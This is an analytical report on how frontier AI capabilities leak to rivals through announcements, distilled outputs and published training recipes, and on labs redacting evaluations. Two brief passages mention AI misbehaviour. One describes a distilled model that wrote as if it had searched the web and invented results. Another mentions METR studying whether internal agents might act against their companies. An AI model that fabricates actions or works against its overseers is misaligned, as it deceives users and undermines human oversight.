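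AlphaFold 2's accuracy also proved hard to match by other means. RoseTTAFold fell short even though its developers knew the five main ideas. OmegaFold, a later program from the company Helixon, predicts structures without an alignment of related proteins. The review *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* describes it as generally less accurate than AlphaFold 2 for well-characterised proteins. DeepMind had published its method before OmegaFold appeared, so groups that wanted the same accuracy could use AlphaFold 2 itself and had less reason to compete with it.

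Some organisations were slow to replicate GPT-3 too. One that set out to do so took nearly two years to succeed, even though it had a paper to work from. A study that counted only DeepMind, which took seven months, would have missed these slower cases.

### What sets the lag

The fast followers were all already close. DeepMind had started building larger language models before GPT-3, the Baker laboratory had one of the best existing protein programs, DeepSeek had R1's training method, and OpenAI had a new model that was unusually good at mathematics. An announcement mainly affects what such a follower works on next. A follower that lacks the chips or staff has to get them first, and an existence proof helps little with that, except by making it easier to raise money.

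The cost of an attempt also matters. Meta had to pay for a very large training run, while the Baker laboratory could try many designs on modest hardware, with some loss of accuracy. The ease of checking the result matters too. The Baker laboratory could compare its predictions with known structures, and OpenAI could check finished proofs with Lean. DeepSeek had no such check for proofs in ordinary language and had to build one before it could train its model.

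Details of a method help followers most when the method is what they lack. The Baker laboratory is the clearest example, since it already had the data and expertise and got the missing ideas from DeepMind's talk. GPT-3's paper contained far more detail than the talk, but the method was not what held most organisations back.

### Do AI agents make hints more valuable?

AI agents can act on a hint much faster than people can, so a hint that would once have gone out of date before anyone could use it can now be valuable. By Buckmaster's account, he and Alpöge had their Euler result on 15 August and would have liked to spend weeks turning it into a readable paper. Before AI agents, a rival that heard about it in September would have had little chance of producing a major related proof before the paper came out, but OpenAI needed less than four days to produce one.

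On the other hand, agents make some hints unnecessary, because a company can try every problem as attempts get cheaper. Suppose a company has a list of 50 open problems and its model can solve exactly one of them. Without a hint, it has to try 25.5 problems on average to find the right one. If each attempt costs $3 million, a hint that identifies the problem saves $73.5 million on average. If each attempt costs $1,000, the same hint saves about $24,500, which hardly justifies the effort of following rumours.

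Researchers are already doing this with smaller problems. Hall reported in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that two research teams submitted proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography three hours apart in July 2026. A member of each team had heard the open question at a talk in Berkeley that month, and both teams had given it to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Nobody had told them that a solution existed. Seyoon Ragavan, on one team, had failed to solve the problem a couple of years earlier and was surprised it was still open. Prabhanjan Ananth, on the other, said that when someone mentions an open problem, people now first check whether GPT can solve it.

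So agents probably make hints more valuable for problems that are expensive to attempt, because a company still has to choose which of those to try, and less valuable for cheap ones. Navier–Stokes was still expensive in September 2026. A better model might solve a problem that hard for a few thousand dollars, and then a rumour about it would hardly affect anyone's plans.

Rebuilding an AI training method differs from proving a theorem because it requires experiments that take time on scarce chips, even if agents can read the literature, write the code and choose the next experiment. DeepSeek's final run for R1-Zero alone took about 198 hours, more than twice as long as OpenAI's agents needed for Navier–Stokes. A hint about a training method could still save months of failed runs, but even a rival that follows it correctly on the first attempt has to wait for the training to finish.

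## Does knowing that a capability is achievable leak more than outputs do?

Which leaks more depends on the rival. A company with a strong base model, plenty of chips and experienced researchers gains more from learning that a capability is achievable, especially with a hint about the method, because it can build the rest itself. A small team can do little with that knowledge, but it can get surprisingly far by training on another model's outputs.

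### What outputs can do

The university group that had built reasoning traces from search trees tried a much simpler method in its second report, *O1 Replication Journey – Part 2* (November 2024). Qin and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba, and a set of Olympiad-level problems with numerical answers. They fine-tuned the model on existing solutions that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten to be longer, and then on tens of thousands of long solutions distilled from OpenAI's reasoning models. They kept some details private because of OpenAI's terms of use.

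The trained model solved 13 of the 30 problems on the two 2024 AIME papers, compared with 12 for o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini. On MATH it scored 87.2%, between o1-preview's 85.5% and o1-mini's 90.0%. Its one-problem AIME lead over o1-preview disappears with OpenAI's own figure of 44.6%, equivalent to 13.4 problems. Zeng and colleagues pointed out that the model had not surpassed o1-mini, which produced the distilled text. The comparison leaves out the Alibaba model's score before training, so it doesn't show how much the distilled text added. Still, ten weeks after o1-preview's release, a university group had roughly matched it on a hard contest without reinforcement learning.

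In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on only 1,000 examples. They collected 59,029 questions and solved them with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which returned its reasoning traces to users. They then selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours, not counting data collection.

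The model solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems before this training and 15 afterwards. Muennighoff and colleagues then kept it from finishing too early by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to end its trace, which raised the score to 17. Gemini itself solved 18.

Only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions were correct, so the model must have learned mainly how to work through a problem rather than new mathematics. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) interprets the result to mean that the pretrained model already had a latent ability to reason. If so, the seven chip-hours understate the total cost, because most of what made them effective came from pretraining that Alibaba had already paid for.

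*DeepSeek-R1* has the most direct comparison between training on outputs and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek started with two copies of the base model Qwen2.5-32B. It trained one with more than 10,000 reinforcement learning updates, much as it had trained R1-Zero, and fine-tuned the other on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1, without any reinforcement learning.

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
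|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

The difference can be even larger for a weak base model. DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 50.4% on AIME 2024, while the original Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.2% after the Hong Kong team's short reinforcement learning run. The comparison isn't fair, but the short run alone probably doesn't explain a 50-point gap.

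This fits Kambhampati's view that reinforcement learning mostly promotes answers a model could already give, whereas a teacher can show it new ones. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. A distilled model solved more problems than its base model however many attempts both had, but reinforcement learning did not extend the range of problems a model could solve. In the Hong Kong team's results, a Mistral model kept its lead over the original even with 128 attempts, which suggests that this limit on reinforcement learning is not universal.

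By contrast, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning beat distillation for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. It did so even when the teacher had eight attempts at every question and the students saw only its correct traces. Changing the set of questions did not reverse the result.

The teachers in those experiments were far weaker than R1. One was a 14-billion-parameter model, and a student can't learn much from a teacher that is only slightly better. But the teachers' weakness can't be the whole explanation, because students did marginally better with smaller teachers. DeepSeek's large set of examples may also have helped. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) describes distillation from a large reasoning model as cheaper and notably more effective than reinforcement learning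 for small models. A small team with access to a leading model is in a position to use distillation this way.

### Where outputs fall short

A student model that only imitates its teacher usually performs worse than the teacher. The table compares five students with the models whose text they learned from. The student of o1-mini has 72 billion parameters, and the other four have 32 billion.

| Teacher | Examples | Student's AIME 2024 score | Teacher's score |
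|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Tens of thousands | 43.3% | 70.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 56.7% | 60.0% |
| R1 | 17,000 | 63.3% | 79.8% |
| R1 | 800,000 | 72.6% | 79.8% |

More data helps, but with diminishing returns. The student trained on 47 times as many R1 examples scored 9.3 points higher. Qin and colleagues warned that distillation limits how capable a student can become, and that groups relying on it would never learn to build such models themselves. But a company can train a distilled model further. DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning to substantially improve its distilled models, and left others to try it.

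*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists two problems besides the ceiling. A small student may fail to learn from solutions that are too complex for it, and it may pick up the teacher's particular flaws.

*Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) finds that when reinforcement learning improves a teacher, part of the improvement does not reach the student, even if the teacher gives feedback on every token of the student's own attempts. A rival that receives only finished text can't get this feedback. On some problems, the teacher succeeds at least occasionally and the student never does. On others, both sometimes succeed, but the teacher does so more reliably. The study treats these as separate learning needs that call for different training.

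What the student does learn may not carry over to unfamiliar tasks. Models generally perform less well on problems unlike their training data, and *Probing to Refine* (2026) finds that distillation makes this worse because the student memorises superficial patterns in the teacher's answers.

Qin and colleagues trained a general-purpose Alibaba model on about 10,750 mathematical examples, half of them translated into Chinese, then tested it on other tasks, with mixed results. Expert ratings of its answers to two sets of general questions rose from 81.6 to 88.0 and from 77.2 to 87.2. But its scores fell from 69.1% to 62.7% on a test of Chinese factual knowledge and from 92.0% to 86.5% on a safety test. The researchers attributed many of the factual errors to the model's longer reasoning. The model sometimes wrote as if it had used a search engine and made up the results.

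A rival also loses a lot when it can't see the reasoning traces. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that the summaries Anthropic shows to developers using Claude are only about a fifth as long as the hidden reasoning. Length is a rough measure of how useful a trace is to a student model, since a good summary could keep the main ideas. But summaries tend to leave out the failed attempts and corrections, which the *s1* model seems to have learned from.

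If a rival has only the final answers, it can ask a model to write reasoning that leads to them, but that reasoning is poor training material. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared traces from a model that was given the answer with traces from one that had to find it, and kept everything else the same. Student models trained on the first kind scored 16.2 percentage points lower on MATH. Most of the damage came from traces that stated the answer early and then justified it. Checking final answers would not catch these traces, because their answers are correct.

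That experiment measured harm more than benefit, because the model already scored 95.2% before training and had little room to improve. Training on honestly derived traces left it at 95.1%. A different instruction, to derive the answer first, also recovered about two-thirds of the loss. Still, the finding suggests that reasoning reconstructed from finished answers, which Anthropic accused DeepSeek of collecting from Claude, is less useful than the original traces.

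Answers without reasoning have another use that avoids this problem. A company with many unsolved questions could have a leading model answer them, then use those answers to calculate rewards in its own reinforcement learning. However, it would reward its model for repeating any mistakes in those answers.

Finally, a rival that depends on outputs needs access to a good teacher model, and needs it again each time the leading models improve. The teacher's developer can close accounts or hide the traces, but it can't take back text that others have already collected, and the rival can switch to another teacher. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the next version of *s1* replaced Gemini's traces with R1's. DeepSeek had released R1's weights, so anyone with enough chips could run the model and generate more traces without asking permission.

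### What an existence proof requires

Everybody who read OpenAI's announcement learned that the capability was achievable, but few could act on it. DeepSeek concluded from its own work that the essentials were hard questions, a base model good enough to learn from them, a reliable way to check the answers and enough computing power. Its early runs failed because the small base models it used weren't good enough. As their answers grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves instead of using the extra length to reason.

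R1-Zero required far more computing than distillation does. It took about 101,000 chip-hours, nearly 15,000 times as many as the final training of the *s1* model. The two used different chips and models of very different sizes, so this ratio compares how many chip-hours the teams used, not how efficient their methods were. DeepSeek had also trained its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens beforehand.

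Skilled staff may be harder to get than chips. DeepSeek lists 18 core contributors to R1 and well over 100 others. Different core contributors handled the update rule, training stability, programming tasks, data labelling and computing infrastructure. A company that knows only that reinforcement learning works has to solve problems in all these areas, and often can't tell which one is making a run fail.

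### A published recipe

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek published its training method, which was more useful to rivals than just knowing that the capability was achievable. Reproductions followed within days. Publishing a method is a third way for a capability to spread, besides existence proofs and outputs.

One of the first was *TinyZero*, which appeared on 24 January. It applied the method to a base model with only 3 billion parameters and two narrow tasks, multiplication and a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to check its own work and search for solutions. Anyone could reproduce this result for less than $30, but the model was far less capable than o1. Fortune (2025) reported that Hugging Face also started Open-R1, a community project to reproduce DeepSeek's work, within days of the release.

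The Hong Kong team followed on 25 January with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 8,000 problems. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote that they had developed and run many of the experiments before R1 came out. This suggests that academic groups were already finding the method for themselves in the months after o1. The team's five-day lag behind R1 therefore can't show how fast a team can follow a recipe.

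Open-Reasoner-Zero was a more serious test. Hu, Han and colleagues (2025), a team of six from the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University, first released it on 18 February. In the full *Open-Reasoner-Zero* paper, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the same 32-billion-parameter base model as DeepSeek's reinforcement learning test and got better scores on AIME, MATH and GPQA Diamond. They used PPO instead of GRPO, dropped DeepSeek's format reward and rewarded only correct answers. After training on about 129,000 problems, they finished with 100 updates on 13,000 hard ones, each of which the model had solved fewer than 4 times in 64 attempts.

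Hu and colleagues emphasise that they needed only a tenth as many updates as DeepSeek, but each of their updates used 8,192 answers, compared with DeepSeek's 512. Their 1,200 updates therefore used about 9.8 million answers, while DeepSeek's 10,000 used about 5.1 million. The project shows that six people could write up a working method within a month, but not that they needed less computing power.

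The most revealing reproduction came on 17 March from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and its academic partners. *DAPO* (2025) describes how the team applied GRPO to the same base model and at first reached only 30% on AIME, 17 points below DeepSeek. The team suspected that DeepSeek had left important details out of its paper. It then made five changes, one after another:

| Change | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
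| GRPO as first tried | 30% |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| Allow larger increases in the probability of a token | 38% |
| Penalise overlong answers gradually | 41% |
| Give every token equal weight, so that long answers count for more | 42% |
| Skip questions on which all the answers are right or all are wrong | 50% |

The ByteDance team's second change was to raise the upper limit of the clip in GRPO's formula from the usual ε = 0.2 to 0.28. At 0.2, one round of training can raise the probability of a token from 1% to at most about 1.2%, so a rare but useful step in an argument becomes common only slowly. DeepSeek's later account supports the suspicion that its recipe had been incomplete. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* discloses that ε was set to 10 in R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, which would allow a rise from 1% to 11%, and that lower values could make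 the model worse.

A large company with a published recipe and a suitable base model still had to find several missing details, and a company with only OpenAI's announcement had far more to find. The reproductions also suggest that part of distillation's advantage in DeepSeek's comparison came from weak reinforcement learning, since other teams beat DeepSeek's 47% with better settings. But even the improved score of 50% was far below the distilled model's 72.6%.

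None of these projects produced a model as good as the full o1 or R1. They reproduced the method on smaller models in eight weeks or less, whereas DeepSeek took 130 days after o1-preview to release a model with comparable scores. The recipe saved time, but the followers also had an easier target and better open software.

### The channels compared

| | Existence proof and direction hint | Outputs | Published recipe |
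|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of using it | High: a strong base model, a large training run and failed experiments | Low: a few chip-hours for the smallest projects, plus collecting the text | From under $30 for a demonstration to a large training run |
| Speed | About four months for o1 | Minutes to days of training once the data are ready | Days for small tasks, one to two months for a 32-billion-parameter model |
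| Ceiling | Set by the rival's own model and skill | Usually below the teacher, without further training | Set by the rival's own model and skill |
| Who can use it | A few well-equipped companies | Almost anyone with an open base model | Research groups with a moderate number of chips, and companies |
| Can the developer close it? | Only by keeping the capability itself quiet | Partly, for new outputs | Only before publication |

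The speed figures are measured from different starting points. A distiller has to wait until the teacher model exists and then collect its text. Qin and colleagues' distilled model appeared two days after DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview, so the first teams to use o1's outputs were no faster than the fastest company to rebuild the method.

### Which rivals gain most

Outputs could not have been enough for DeepSeek or Moonshot. Until December 2024, the only o1 models outsiders could use were o1-preview and o1-mini. A company that only imitated them would probably have ended up below both o1-mini and the goal OpenAI had announced. R1-Zero surpassed both on AIME, using a method OpenAI had only hinted at. Rivals can learn from an existence proof that a capability is achievable before they can copy any of its outputs, and the proof doesn't limit how far they can take the capability.

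A small team is in the opposite position. Qin and colleagues tried both approaches within about ten weeks. In their first report, they used OpenAI's clues to design their own training data, and their best 7-billion-parameter model scored 47.2% on MATH. They later reached 87.2% with distilled text and a 72-billion-parameter model. The much stronger base model surely accounts for a large part of the difference, but with distilled text they also no longer needed the search trees and step-scoring models they had struggled to build the first time.

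Some companies and research groups fall between these extremes because they can afford reinforcement learning on a mid-sized open model but not years of trial and error. They probably gain most from a recipe. Open-Reasoner-Zero, for example, could start from a method known to work and focus on improving it.

Which channel leaks more also depends on what a developer wants to prevent. Outputs are the bigger concern for a developer worried about misuse by many small groups, because hundreds of groups can use them to build a model somewhat worse than the original. If the developer is more worried about losing its lead, it has more reason to worry about what its announcements reveal. Knowing that a capability is achievable helps far fewer groups, but those groups can match the original model and then overtake it.

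### When a rival uses several channels

One objection is that a serious rival will use both channels. It can learn from an announcement that reinforcement learning works, then use another model's outputs to make its own training run easier.

Distillation can help reinforcement learning, which needs some correct attempts to learn from. If distillation raises a model's success rate on a certain kind of problem from 0.5% to 10%, the chance that all 16 attempts at a problem fail drops from about 92% to 19%. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) describes a method that combines a teacher's guidance with rewards for correct answers. The method quickly reduced the share of questions on which every attempt failed, and kept it lower than either distillation or reinforcement learning did alone.

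Companies already combine imitation with reinforcement learning using their own models' outputs, as DeepSeek did with R1's cold-start traces. A rival could instead train on another company's traces before reinforcement learning, and the final model might then exceed the teacher because the later training is not imitation. The limit on what a model can learn from outputs therefore offers much less protection against a company that can also run reinforcement learning.

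The accusations that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026 describe this kind of rival. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, which is 150 times as many examples as Muennighoff and colleagues used, but less than a fifth of the 800,000 on which DeepSeek fine-tuned R1. That would be more than enough to give a model a better start before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had already trained R1-Zero to reason without a teacher model, so the likely benefit to such a capable company is some saved time and computing power.

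## Can a developer hide that a method works, and what does hiding cost?

If strong rivals can act on the knowledge that a method works, even without its details, a developer has a reason to hide that it works. The developer can often keep the details secret, but it can't easily hide that the method exists once it sells the result. In November 2026, two leading companies treated this kind of information in opposite ways. Anthropic cut most of the best evidence from an outside assessment of how fast its research was speeding up, while OpenAI published a record of how fast its base models were improving.

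### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal data and researchers. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

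Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it removed confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed what it could and could not discuss, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises both sides.

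| Evidence | Could METR publish it? |
|---|---|
| Overall estimate: about 2 times the earlier rate, with 1.3 or 3 times also plausible | Yes |
| Growth of a combined benchmark score: 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Yes |
| A guess that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration | Yes |
| Key intermediate measures | No |
| Estimates of algorithmic progress | No |
| Details of bottlenecks and forecasts | No |

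Anthropic let METR publish evidence that the speedup is possible but cut most of the hints about which direction to take. A rival can learn from the public version that AI tools can help a leading company roughly double its pace, but not which parts of the work gained most or what limits the rest. The bottlenecks might have been the most useful part for a rival, which could have spent its money on removing them first.

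Some hints were left unredacted. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, so a rival can infer that it need not simply buy more chips. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and that AI help had led them to try far more ideas.

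Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR recorded the company's reasons without endorsing them.

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. White (2026) gave the same reason, that the information could speed up other developers, and accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify.

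The reason is plausible for a public document. It is less convincing for a parliamentary committee, which does not build AI models and might be able to read a confidential document in private. White does not discuss that possibility in the letter. Anthropic may fear leaks, but White also writes that METR's findings are serious and that the committee is right to examine them.

### Evaluators as a possible leak

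Companies also worry that evaluators could take secrets to a rival. On 13 October, Reuters reported on talks between evaluators and two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, citing two people who knew about the talks. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, recounts that until at least 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could make public. They were most concerned about evaluators who work inside the companies. The parties discussed having company staff watch the evaluators and banning evaluators from working at two companies at once.

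In September, both companies had promised to let reviewers work as they saw fit. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI denied seeking a veto over entire reports. It said it normally removes confidential details and lets reviewers disclose that the cuts were large.

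METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know what an unreleased model can do, when they will evaluate it and which company made it. They refer to the model by a codename. These rules hide the existence of a capability as well as the method behind it.

Evaluators don't always need to rely on trade secrets. In early 2026, METR studied whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against the companies' wishes. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* says the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed. Yet METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to the conclusions.

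An evaluator can describe a model's misbehaviour without explaining how the company trained it. Reporting on research speed without revealing which methods work is harder, because good evidence that research is speeding up includes measurements of what is working.

### What OpenAI disclosed about pretraining

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, contains figures that companies normally keep private. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but he thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing them. He proposed that companies use such figures to compare their models and set common standards.

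The figures measure how well a base model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The log-perplexity is

L = −(1/N) · Σᵢ ln pᵢ,

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th one. A lower L means better predictions. Raising e to the power −L turns the result back into a typical probability (the geometric mean). The log-perplexities below are OpenAI's, as given in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

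| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| The range where OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

OpenAI plotted the log-perplexity of 13 models on the same text from its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the public models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

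OpenAI disclosed much less about the cause. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wanted to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without that chart, a rival can't tell how much of the gain came from larger training runs and how much from better data or algorithms. For o1, OpenAI had at least shown that accuracy rose smoothly with compute.

The curve itself is also in doubt. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that scores depend on the test data and on how a model divides text into tokens, which makes companies' scores hard to compare. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, since OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test text.

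The measure also leaves out the advance made with o1. OpenAI said writing a chain of thought does not reduce a model's perplexity, and the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Mowshowitz infers that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from training after the base model, including the move to reasoning models.

If the curve is sound, it shows that pretraining can still improve quickly. It also gives rivals a weak hint about what to work on, since a company that had moved most of its budget to reinforcement learning might now put some of it back into base models. But OpenAI's test text is private, so a rival can't measure its own model on the same scale to calculate how far behind it is.

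Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspects that the unredacted METR report contains equivalent figures for Anthropic's models, though he said he had no inside information. If he is right, one company published the kind of number that the other withheld from Parliament.

The disagreement is partly about what the numbers are for. Sam Altman wrote that he hoped the field could agree on common limits. Companies can't easily agree to limit a quantity that none of them will disclose, or check that the others are complying. But a competitor may respond to a falling curve by working faster, and OpenAI had no limit in place when it published.

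### When a warning is also a hint

A public security warning can help attackers as well as the people who need to protect themselves. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to resist quantum computers. The papers presented results found by an internal Claude model, including a new attack. Because the papers were public, outside experts could examine them. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group found that the attack does not break the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but it expects the attack to improve.

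Other findings, about encryption already in wide use, remain unpublished. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that they led US officials to urge a faster switch to newer methods that week, though the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic and OpenAI had told the government about weaknesses they had found. The companies said in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

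An attacker can learn from these statements that AI models have found weaknesses in current encryption and that governments take them seriously. That may be enough reason to have a model look for the same weaknesses. But banks and software makers also need a reason to start replacing their encryption sooner, which can take years. If the companies had stayed silent, attackers might have found the weaknesses later, but defenders would also have started later.

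The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' joint statement announced no pause. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, arguing that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

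Her argument is strongest if other groups have models that can find the same weaknesses. If nobody else is close to having such models, a pause could allow time to replace the encryption. The companies can't know which is true, and by discussing the findings in public they make it more likely that others will look for the weaknesses.

### How news of a capability gets out

A developer that sells a capability has to let customers see it. OpenAI could hide o1's reasoning traces, for example, but not the correct answers that made people want to pay for the model.

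Outsiders can also infer a lot from published numbers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results on four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. By April, three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models.

One figure about internal work led to a more specific estimate. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of a researcher at the company, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. A simple formula illustrates how such an inference can work:

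research output = Cˢ · W¹⁻ˢ,

where C is the amount of code, W is the amount of other work and s is the weight of coding in research. If C rises eightfold and W stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8ˢ. That is 2 when s is one-third and about 2.8 when s is one-half. Others at METR disagree with Kwa, and a company can produce a lot of extra code without learning much more. Still, Kwa published his estimate in July, four months before METR's redacted assessment.

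Companies that want to raise money have to show investors growth. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, used the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, as a sign of progress. That revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. Revenue is a poor guide to a company's methods because it also depends on prices and sales, but a rival who sees it may decide that a line of work is worth paying for.

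Safety reports can reveal capabilities too. In August 2026, Anthropic described an unreleased system, Model 2, that scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suggested in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic might have kept the model private because it was too dangerous or too specialised, or because releasing it might speed up others' progress. On a broader benchmark index, Model 2 was only about a month's progress ahead.

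Employees also pass on knowledge. John Schulman's remark about reinforcement learning helped Ai2 with Tülu 3, and a rumour about other people's mathematics was enough for OpenAI to start work on Navier–Stokes.

But leaks don't always persuade people. Press reports about Q* and Strawberry led to no rival to o1 in ten months. Outsiders also misjudged research speed in 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. So a developer can hide the size of an advance for some time, even if people suspect there is one.

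A capability is easiest to hide when a company uses it only internally. In the past, that meant giving up most of the income it could earn. Now a model that speeds up AI research can be worth building even if it has no customers, because it can help build its successor. A company with such a model would have more reason to keep its best model private, and a rival watching only product releases would learn about it late.

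### What outsiders lose

The August risk report shows how secrecy can change what the public learns. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, according to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

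The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR could make that judgement because it had the private report and other internal data. A regulator with only the public version would have had less reason to question the company's conclusion.

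Withholding evidence prevents outside scientists from settling disagreements. METR's benchmark estimate is 1.9, but other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers it to 1.4. The withheld evidence helped METR choose among these values, but other researchers have to accept METR's judgement or leave the question open. Bot Mutiny adds that METR admitted that criticism of redactions could affect its future access, which gives readers another reason to want an independent check.

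Disclosing evidence allows more useful criticism. METR noted that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, but the report summarised the results, including those of a survey of staff about their use of AI. In its review that May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and objected to the survey's sample size, question wording and framing. If Anthropic had left the survey out, nobody outside the company could have pointed out those faults.

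Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions in the November assessment, but accepted them if Anthropic would otherwise have refused to take part. That is a fair defence of METR's decision to publish, but it may not apply to a government, which can require access. Mowshowitz endorsed a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic.

A developer could also show sensitive evidence to a few people without publishing it. *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* summarises a METR note that suggested sharing such evidence with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. Rivals would learn less than they would from a public report, and officials could still check the claims that matter for safety.

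### Does secrecy buy useful time?

Many proposals for controlling AI focus on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A developer can keep weights from users by offering the model only through an interface, as OpenAI did with o1. But DeepSeek and Moonshot built comparable models without o1's weights, so protecting those weights better would not have stopped either company.

Export controls on chips restrict something that rivals do need. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that DeepSeek's R1 did not show the controls had failed. He said reinforcement learning for reasoning was new, so companies could make large gains while spending little on it, and several could reach similar results. He expected companies without enough chips to fall behind as others spent far more on each stage of training. He thought AI systems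 better than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips.

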